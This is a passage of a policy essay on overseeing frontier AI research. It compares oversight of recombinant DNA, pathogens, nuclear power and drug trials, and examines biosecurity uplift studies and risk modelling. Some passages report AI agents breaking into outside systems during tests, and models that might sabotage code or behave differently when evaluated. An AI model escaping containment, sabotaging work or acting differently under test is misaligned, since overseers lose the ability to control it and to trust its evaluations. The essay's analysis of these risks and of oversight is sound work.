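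Outsiders could not enforce any of these limits from a distance. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, compares them with arms control. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from far away, and later treaties limited missiles because satellites could count them. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Someone would have to be inside the company, with access to records of what its chips were doing. Lawmakers would therefore have to set up embedded evaluators or supervisors before a speed limit could work.

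### Matching the measure to the argument

The table lists the mildest measure that would address each concern if it is justified. It doesn't rate how likely each danger is.

| Justification | Least restrictive measure that answers it | Why something milder falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot see which models a company uses internally, or what goes wrong | Compulsory confidential reports on internal models and incidents | Companies with bad news can decline to volunteer it |
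| Models in training or testing can break into outside systems | Isolation and monitoring rules, with outside audits | Victims learn from a report only after the damage |
| Someone may steal unreleased weights | Security rules for the whole company, with outside audits | A company has little reason to pay for protecting everyone else |
| Staff may misuse an internal model | Access controls and records that embedded evaluators can inspect | The people misusing the model may also write the company's reports |
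| Researchers may stop understanding AI's work | Comprehension audits, starting with a pilot | Figures on how much code staff approve do not show that they understand it |
| Internal systems change faster than periodic reviews can follow | Supervision with continuing access and power to order changes | An annual audit describes a system that no longer exists |
| AI research may start to accelerate itself | Compulsory measurement now; a waiting period if the figures show strong acceleration | Measurement alone cannot slow anything down |
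| Competition punishes careful companies | The same compulsory rule for every frontier company, however light | A voluntary promise lasts only while competitors keep theirs |
| A particular training run could cause a catastrophe | A safety case that a regulator must accept before the run continues | A review at release comes after the danger has begun |
| Nobody knows how to control a system more capable than people | A ban or pause on building such systems, with international verification | No safety case could succeed, and a ban in one country leaves others free to build them |

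## How other fields oversee dangerous research

Governments have used many of these measures on other kinds of research. They have paused virus experiments, licensed reactors and halted drug trials before anyone had a product to sell. Both sides of the AI debate cite such cases. How strong each case is as evidence depends on who the overseers were, what they could stop, how well the oversight worked and how closely the research resembles frontier AI.

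### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some scientists feared that the virus could cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that another biologist phoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later.

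In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter calling on colleagues to stop certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the risks. No law required this, but most researchers seem to have complied.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Nearly all were life scientists, with a few journalists and lawyers, according to Connecticut Public (2025). They agreed to match precautions to the risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories, graded from P1 to P4, or weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

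The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It had already set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, whose first members were all scientists. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, ordered that the committee include members of the public, who then held about a third of its 25 seats. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and others protested, fearing that laypeople would not understand the science. The enlarged committee kept revising the guidelines every few months, mostly to relax them, so adding public members evidently did not stop research.

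NIH could withhold grants from a laboratory that broke the guidelines, but companies that took no federal money had no grants to lose. Congress considered extending the guidelines to private industry but never did. The biggest difference with frontier AI is that private companies pay for nearly all of the research. Funders can still set conditions on academic work, and Stanford has made some AI grants depend on an ethics review, but such conditions would not apply to a large training run at OpenAI.

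Nobody has documented an epidemic caused by an escaped recombinant organism. This is only weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because most biologists later concluded that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

### How one city filled the gap

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than NIH. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, and the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors, a former mayor and a sociologist. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, the board met in public twice a week through the autumn while scientists explained their proposed experiments.

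The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines plus some stricter rules, including health monitoring for laboratory staff. The city made these rules law in February 1977 and also banned P4 work. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that he could not do experiments that NIH allowed.

The board thought its mixed membership had helped. According to Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, its members never worried that the universities might lose grants or researchers. Scientists did worry about such losses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting at Asilomar that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and that scientists trying to control cancer should accept some risk. He may have been right, but the precautions would also have slowed his own work.

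Unlike the federal guidelines, the city's law could bind companies, but some came anyway. The biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980, partly because one of its executives thought the political battle there was over, while nearby towns remained unpredictable. It accepted inspections and health monitoring but objected to a full permit review every year, which could have closed a plant after the company had spent millions on it. A rival, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Residents objected, Somerville considered a ban, and the company left.

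Scheffler concludes that stable local rules helped the industry grow. But both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and several Californian firms looked for towns with lenient rules. The Cambridge case is therefore good evidence that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but weak evidence that the rules helped. AI companies can also move some of their work more easily than a firm with fermentation tanks can, so a single city would have less power over them.

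### What Asilomar left out

Critics of Asilomar say that the scientists kept control by narrowing the question. Baltimore, one of the organisers, said in his opening remarks that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and then excluded the subject from discussion. A working group had just written that military use was perhaps the greatest danger and called for a treaty against it. The organisers left that out of the statement participants voted on.

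They also excluded the genetic modification of people. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting focused "on the means, not the ends". Susan Wright, another historian, argues in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again* that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary safety controls.

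Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Matthew Meselson, who knew both bacterial genetics and biological weapons, did not attend. Science for the People, a left-wing group that sent an open letter calling for public participation, was also absent. A member of the group said that sending one leftist to a conference of 150 people would have been "a set-up".

The organisers kept the agenda narrow because they had only four days, and an argument over military research could have used up all of them. Baltimore told the meeting that participants disagreed about whether limits on weapons work were a practical matter or a philosophical one about free inquiry. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* credits the meeting with shaping the biosafety levels that laboratories use to classify risk.

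Defenders can also point out that a separate treaty between states dealt with biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting. In 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was already using the technique in a secret weapons programme called FERMENT, which a discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped.

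This is a good reason to hold a narrow meeting, but it does little to justify treating the meeting's conclusions as a full assessment of the technology. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how American debate after Asilomar moved away from the ethics of altering people and towards regulation and accidental leaks. AI engineers could similarly agree on how to seal a sandbox without ever discussing what the military, or their company's managers, will do with the model inside it.

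### Dangerous viruses and bacteria

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or bacterium a new ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, though NIH exempted several projects. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review by the health department. Only a handful of projects went through that review, partly because the funding agencies decided which projects to refer.

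A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed with no new policy and that NIH appeared to still be funding risky work. The replacement came more than ten months late.

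The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), now in force, forbids federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research counts as dangerous if it is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as a virus that resists vaccines, and the result could seriously harm society. A national review body examines borderline projects before they receive money and should normally report within 90 days. The funding agency makes the final decision after receiving the body's recommendation.

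Its members must include specialists in microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics and public health, and none may have a conflict of interest. Each research institution also needs its own committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences. The government encourages institutions to add local residents but does not require it.

Two of the rules would transfer well to AI. The first requires a researcher whose experiment may have become dangerous to stop at once and report it within 24 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. A similar rule for AI could have required OpenAI to stop and report in May 2026, when one of its teams saw signs that agents had reached the internet. The second lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers state that their work is not covered. California and New York have no equivalent check on developers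 that decide they have nothing to report.

The policy also replaces a list of regulated organisms with a judgement about consequences. A list is clear but, like a compute threshold, misses new dangers. A judgement can cover them, but only if experts roughly agree on what an experiment is likely to produce. Virologists can draw on decades of work with related viruses, while AI researchers have much less evidence for predicting what a training run will produce.

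The policy has little power over private research. An institution that takes federal money must report dangerous work that others pay for, but one that takes none is only encouraged to follow the rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, so a company could use AI to design a more dangerous virus without breaking these rules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government chose to monitor this use of AI rather than ban it.

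It is too early to judge the results. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the national review body, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

### Nuclear research and power

After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Act restricted information about nuclear weapons and gave the US government a monopoly on fissile material. Officials used the secrecy rules against their critics. Scientists who had campaigned for civilian control faced accusations of communism, and their lawyers often could not see the evidence. Earlier, after physicists voluntarily adopted secrecy in 1940, Soviet physicists noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and took this as a sign that a bomb was possible.

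Nuclear power is a better precedent for AI because Congress opened it to private companies in 1954. A company traditionally needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it, so officials review the design years before the company sells any electricity. University research reactors need licences too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps its own inspectors at every commercial plant. Amodei wants something close to this for AI companies, except that the nuclear inspectors work for the government.

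In the United States, an independent committee of experts reviews reactor safety and publishes its advice. When someone contests a licence, the case usually goes to a board of one lawyer and two technical specialists. Until 1975 a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs because of this conflict of interest.

Licensing did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The 12-member commission that investigated it included a nuclear engineer, a sociologist and a woman who lived nearby. It concluded that the main problems lay with people, including poor training and confusing control rooms, and that regulators had concentrated too much on equipment. An assessment of an AI model alone would likewise miss problems such as staff not understanding the warnings they see, which happened at OpenAI.

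The accident released little radiation, and the safety record of American reactors is otherwise good. The industry also built almost no new reactors for decades. Licensing was one reason, along with high interest rates and weak demand, but economists disagree about how much licensing contributed.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies run very expensive sites that are hard to hide. But nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by weighing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if that much went missing, the accounts would show a gap. Officials could count AI chips in the same way, but that would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

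### Drug trials

The 2023 white paper compared a licence to release an AI model with drug approval. But drug regulators get involved long before approval. An American company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives a new drug to its first volunteer. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin, and the agency can still stop it later. These rules apply regardless of who pays for the research.

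A separate ethics board must also approve the trial. It needs at least five members, including one scientist, one person whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Trials usually start with a few dozen people and expand to hundreds or thousands only if the early results are acceptable.

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so the system stops many useless or harmful ones. It also takes years and costs a great deal, and some patients die waiting for drugs that turn out to work.

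Review before a trial can miss a danger that nobody understands. In London in 2006, regulators and an ethics committee approved the first human test of a drug called TGN1412, which had looked safe in monkeys. Six healthy volunteers received it within minutes of each other, and all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. Regulators now expect researchers to wait between the first doses. In a risky test like OpenAI's message board, which had about 1,200 agents, an AI developer could take the same precaution by starting with a few agents and watching them before adding more.

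Drug developers need the FDA's permission before they give a new drug to a person, but the FDA does not license every experiment in a chemistry laboratory. The nearest equivalent for AI is the point at which a model gets tools that could let it affect outside systems, which often happens during training. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, however, the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into had not agreed to the risk.

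A drug also stays the same molecule throughout its trials, whereas an AI model changes often during development. Research would nearly stop if each change to an internal model needed a new 30-day review. Continuing oversight, as in bank supervision, would therefore suit AI better.

### China's review of AI research

China applies ethics review to AI research. Ten government departments adopted the current measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. The measures cover research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health or the environment, whether or not it leads to a product.

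In China, companies, universities and research institutes that work on AI must set up ethics committees. The official text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, requires each committee to include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a normal review. The project leader submits the planned algorithms, data sources, tests and emergency plans. The committee then has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes and another review, or reject it. It can later suspend or end a project if the risks change.

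Some projects also need a second review by experts whom the government organises. The list, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, has three categories:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

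The list does not mention hacking, stolen weights or AI that builds its successors. A sandboxed hacking test might fall into the third category, but the wording is ambiguous. A project may also skip the second review if it already needs government registration or approval that includes ethical requirements. This could exempt many chatbots.

The rules also serve a political purpose. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which presents the 2025 draft, describes the committees' job as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". A democracy could copy the procedure without that aim, but the example shows that a broad test such as "public order" can easily turn safety review into political control.

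In May the Chinese government began a pilot in selected provinces, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The government has published no results, so outsiders cannot tell how often committees reject a project. The committee usually belongs to the organisation whose research it reviews, which gives it a reason to approve the work. Still, the measures weaken the claim that any American oversight of AI research would be a burden that China does not share.

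### What carries over to frontier AI

The older precedents differ from frontier AI, and from each other, in ways that affect which rules could work.

| Field | Source of the overseers' power | Reach over private research | What officials can count | Understanding of accidents | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Federal grants, then some local laws | Only where local law applied | Laboratories and volumes of bacteria | Escape was easy to imagine, but its effects were uncertain | Years |
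| Dangerous pathogens | Federal grants | Weak | Laboratories and samples, though organisms multiply | Good for infections of staff, poorer for altered viruses | Months or years |
| Nuclear power | Licences required by law | Strong | Reactors and fissile material | Engineers can model most failures | Decades |
| Drug trials | Permission required by law | Strong | Doses and volunteers | Partly predictable from animal tests | Years, with an unchanged drug |
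| Frontier AI | Mostly disclosure laws | Varies by state and country | Chips and data centres, but not copies of weights | Escapes from tests are documented; worse failures are speculative | Days or months |

Oversight before release is normal for dangerous research. In each of these fields, it begins when the work could first harm someone, usually well before there is anything to sell. That supports rules on containment once an AI model can act on other systems. It supports licensing every large training run less strongly, because nuclear and drug regulators know much more about the failures they try to prevent. The record also suggests that AI rules need a basis in law, since rules tied to research grants did not cover private companies.

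The precedents consistently support including specialists in the technology on a review body. They also suggest that outsiders can notice dangers the specialists overlook. When Biogen wanted to open its Cambridge laboratory, the city's review board looked into where the waste would go. Many buildings near the site were connected to wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were known to leak into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it left the building. The board's concern about the drains proved justified in June 1982, when a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said that the bacteria were harmless.

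Nobody has tested whether mixed panels usually judge better than other panels, and a few good examples do not prove it. The case for independence is stronger, because a company can fill a committee with lawyers and ethicists and still choose people who will approve its plans. The Cambridge board could press Biogen about its waste because the city had appointed the board's members and the company could not dismiss them.

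## Which disciplines each step of a risk assessment needs

Some parts of a risk assessment need particular skills, whether or not mixed panels judge better overall. A virologist can't predict how a model will behave after another month of training, and a machine-learning engineer can't tell whether a beginner could keep cells alive in a dish. The table splits an assessment into six steps, which simplify the usual stages of risk management.

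| Step | Question | Disciplines with methods for it | What tends to go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | What could cause harm, and to whom? | Safety engineering, security, the science of the field at risk | The list covers only dangers that the model's builders already test for |
| Measure capabilities | What can the model do? | Machine learning, the science of the field, statistics, psychology | A good score on a test that has little to do with the danger |
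| Trace the path to harm | What else has to happen before anyone gets hurt? | The science of the field, security, psychology | People treat an ability as if it were already a disaster |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | How often might it happen, and how bad would it be? | Statistics, epidemiology, economics, research on terrorism | A guess passes for a measurement |
| Judge acceptability | Is the remaining risk worth taking, and who may decide? | Law, ethics, economics | Technical staff make a political choice without noticing |
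| Verify safeguards | Do the protections work in practice? | Security, safety engineering, organisational studies | A filter passes every test, but nobody has switched it on |

Biological misuse is a good case to work through because researchers have studied it more carefully than most AI dangers. The worry is that a model could help someone with little training make and release a dangerous virus or bacterium.

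### Finding the hazards

Safety engineers have structured methods for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a group applies prompt words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system. For an AI service, "more" might lead someone to ask what happens if one customer opens a thousand accounts, and "no" might lead them to ask what happens when nobody reads the alerts.

For biological misuse, the group also needs a biologist who knows where beginners usually fail, and someone who has studied the people who might attempt an attack. AI specialists can tell them which of a model's abilities are new. Developers working alone tend to look at what they know how to test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, and pay less systematic attention to who can access it and what it is connected to. Those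 connections matter because a model running an automated laboratory poses a different hazard from the same model answering questions.

Past incidents are a limited guide to AI risk because many incident databases rely on voluntary reports. They contain the events that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or most serious ones.

### Measuring what the model can do

AI researchers usually measure a model's ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring scheme. They need biologists to write and check the tasks in a biology benchmark. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to a researcher's personal post published by METR (2026).

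Models do less well on other tests. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 tasks from changes scientists had made to published laboratory procedures during real experiments. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than o3, scored 59.2%, and the eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Someone who had seen only one of these two results could badly misjudge how good the models are at laboratory biology. Psychologists who design tests call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

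Both benchmarks test a model alone, but misuse involves a person. An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

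But the models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. The novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability, and a benchmark cannot measure that shortfall. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, and they knew whether they had AI.

### From a correct answer to a working experiment

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that assessors should treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. An attacker using a model would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, and release the result without being stopped. Jackson and colleagues call such systems sociotechnical, meaning the outcome depends on people and organisations as well as the technology.

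Biologists disagree about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and can hardly write down. If the work depends on it heavily, a model could explain a procedure perfectly and still leave a beginner unable to carry it out. Someone has to watch beginners at a laboratory bench to find out, because more expertise in machine learning will not settle the question.

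Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A computer randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no other teaching. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial is not known to cause disease.

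The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI reduces the chance of success, and at the high end it more than doubles it. The group with AI also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

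### What each discipline added to the trial

Biologists defined success by what was in the sample, so no participant could pass just by describing the method fluently. The statistical design came from medicine. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and without the registration someone could have presented that task as the main result.

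Choosing the models and preparing the course on how to use them drew on knowledge of machine learning. Methods from psychology produced some of the most useful clues. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners may have most needed to see someone do the work, which they could not get from text.

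An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered whether publishing the trial's results would help an attacker, and approved publication. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helped fund the trial. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the trial could not settle

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of "no significant difference" does not mean that AI made no difference.

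Real attackers might also get less or more help from AI than the estimate suggests. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did simplified tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to find equipment and make everything work together. On the other hand, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and a determined attacker could practise for longer than 156 hours. Models have also improved, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites later work suggesting that current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus.

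The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. They would notice more of a model's mistakes and know what to ask next, so AI might help them more than it helps novices, or help them with harder work. But there are fewer of them, and they need less help. An assessor therefore needs security specialists to judge which kind of attacker matters most.

The trial tested whether a beginner could produce the right result with a model's help, which a benchmark of the model's answers doesn't measure. In one task the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and a beginner may not know enough to recognise such an error. Even experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) overestimated how easily participants would turn knowledge into results. Before the trial, they expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to complete the core tasks.

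Benchmarks are still useful despite the trial's results. They are quick and cheap to run, and a model that fails an easy one is unlikely to help anyone much. A high score is a reason to run a slower experiment with people.

### How likely, and how bad

A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity. The trial can supply one of these estimates, but small uncertainties grow quickly when several steps depend on each other.

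If an attack needs four successes in a row and AI multiplies the chance of each by the same amount, the trial's central estimate of 1.42 would make an attack about four times as likely. A multiplier of 0.74 would make it 70% less likely, and one of 2.62 would make it 47 times as likely. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume the same multiplier at every step, and there was no such compounding across the trial's core tasks.

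The trial also can't show how many people would attempt an attack, or how far a disease would spread. Those estimates come from terrorism research and epidemiology, and researchers often have to rely on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports forecasters' estimates of the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Those who had predicted the trial's results well gave much the same answers as those who had not, so accuracy about the laboratory work did not resolve the disagreement.

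*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts on a similar question from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A fivefold rise is a lot to base partly on a benchmark, given the gap the trial later found between test scores and laboratory work.

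GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a more explicit calculation. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report treats as 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. That figure is an average over many years, most of which would have no deaths. The numbers imply that an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people.

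GovAI's web page for the same report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths, which implies 2 million deaths per epidemic. The difference hardly matters given the uncertainty in the estimates.

The share of people who completed all three core tasks did not rise by 10 points in the trial, but the results don't quite rule out such a rise. The 95% interval for the main outcome has an upper end of 2.62, which would raise 6.6% to about 17%. Even a rise that large would be on simpler tasks than the work GovAI had in mind. GovAI's report is most useful because readers can see each assumption and replace the ones that seem wrong.

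### Who can say that a risk is acceptable

Some industries have numerical limits on acceptable risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death from a plant above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets such a limit, but the limit reflects what a society will tolerate, and in both cases a public authority set it.

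Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add protections. Such a threshold is easier to test than a limit on harm, but it doesn't specify how much harm the company thinks it is acceptable to expose other people to.

Companies often ask instead how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. The answer depends heavily on what they compare the model with. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, and its developer approves the increase as small. After ten such increases, the risk is 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

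Economists can help compare a risk with the cost of reducing it. GovAI values its figure of 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. On those numbers, a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed a tenth of the added risk would be well worth the money. But a cost-benefit calculation does not show whether a company may impose a risk on people who get none of the profit, which is a matter for ethics and law. It also works poorly when nobody knows the probabilities.

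*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that many groups help set thresholds, with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. This is reasonable, but the margin would be hard to choose. If informed forecasters disagree by a factor of 200, a margin wide enough to cover all their estimates could make the limit impossible to meet, while a narrower one would mean deciding that some of the forecasters are wrong.

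### Checking the safeguards

The trial used models with their filters off, so it cannot show whether the filters would have stopped anyone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. These were honest volunteers using models from 2025, but their reports suggest that a developer shouldn't assume its own filter works.

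Security specialists test protections by attacking them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Safety engineers prefer to design a danger out rather than rely on guards, such as filters, or on instructions, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For AI, the closest equivalent is to leave the relevant material out of a model's training data. There is some evidence that this can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well for simple tendencies such as using abusive language.

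Other failures are organisational. For eleven months, Anthropic had no biological filters on its contractors' conversations. A technical test of how well the filters worked would have missed this, but a person who asked where the company ran them might have found it. Some protections lie outside AI companies, such as checks on who buys dangerous biological materials. An assessor who knows only about models may give these too little weight, and so overestimate the danger or recommend the wrong remedy.

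### What carries over from reactors and aircraft

Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of rare disasters for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use two techniques on a large scale. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial failure, such as a loss of power, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Engineers measure how often the parts fail and combine the results, so they can estimate the chance of a meltdown without having to observe one.

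This requires a fairly complete list of what can fail. A reactor has a fixed purpose and known parts, whereas a general-purpose model can do things its developers never thought to test. Models also change within months. Unlike a pump, an attacker or a capable agent might look for a way around the safety system. A failure rate measured last year may therefore not apply to current models or attackers.

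The estimates also depend on each other, like the claims in a safety case. An AI model that gets better at writing malicious software will probably get better at hiding it too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a risk model with ten quantities has 45. Most current risk models for AI assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. Adding the relationships would require data that nobody has, so a more detailed risk model can easily be less reliable.

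The results are also hard to check because the catastrophes in these AI risk models have not happened, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single links in the chain with randomised trials, and the work of Hong and colleagues could do this for laboratory skill.

They also suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. If the models' estimates of a danger differ but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, a regulator can act on that result. Comparing safeguards is probably the best use of such models at present. Setting a legal limit is more demanding because it requires an estimate of how bad things could be at worst. A risk model that covers only a few scenarios may instead give a lower bound on the risk.

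Several of the people who wrote the paper developed the two methods it compares and hope to see the field grow, which makes their frankness about its weaknesses more convincing. At a workshop they held, 22 experts noted that few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well enough to give meaningful estimates. Some researchers have tried using AI models as substitute experts. The models' answers can look plausible, but this approach relies on AI to estimate its own danger.

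Enough of the nuclear methods carries over to AI to be useful. Breaking a disaster into steps shows which step is hardest for an attacker and which assumption has the least evidence behind it. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of these methods by Wisakanto and colleagues that places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions, without claiming an exact probability. For now, giving a band is more honest than giving a figure such as one in a billion.

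### Loss of control has no home discipline

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Automated research might lead to it if AI systems did so much of the work on their successors that people failed to notice a fault passing from one system to the next.

Researchers can measure how much AI helps with biological misuse by comparing what people can do with and without it. Such an uplift study doesn't work for loss of control, which cannot happen without an AI system. There are no accident statistics either. The closest evidence is the 2026 break-ins, but the agents in the best-understood cases were trying to finish a test, and the public knows mainly about companies that searched their records. Nobody can use these cases to calculate a yearly rate for far worse events.

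Even describing the path to harm is hard. Security specialists have MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods real attackers use, but Jackson and colleagues report that loss of control has no equivalent. Biological weapons have none either, though assessors can at least ask a virologist whether a procedure would work.

Several disciplines each understand part of the risk of loss of control. Machine-learning researchers study how training can produce unintended goals. Security engineers can treat a model as they would an employee they do not trust. Psychologists know a good deal about how people stop checking a machine that is usually right, and organisational researchers have studied how companies miss warnings, as OpenAI did in May 2026. Economists can estimate how fast automated research might go.

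An assessment by any one of these groups alone could be seriously wrong. AI specialists might test whether a model sabotages code but not check whether reviewers have time to read the code. Organisational researchers might find the reviews thorough without realising that the model behaves differently when tested.

Experiments could still answer some of the questions. Researchers might plant faults in AI-written code, randomly assign reviewers a light or heavy workload, and count how many faults each group finds. Like the laboratory trial, this would provide evidence about one link in the chain. The experiment's weakness is that a capable model might hide a fault better than a researcher would.

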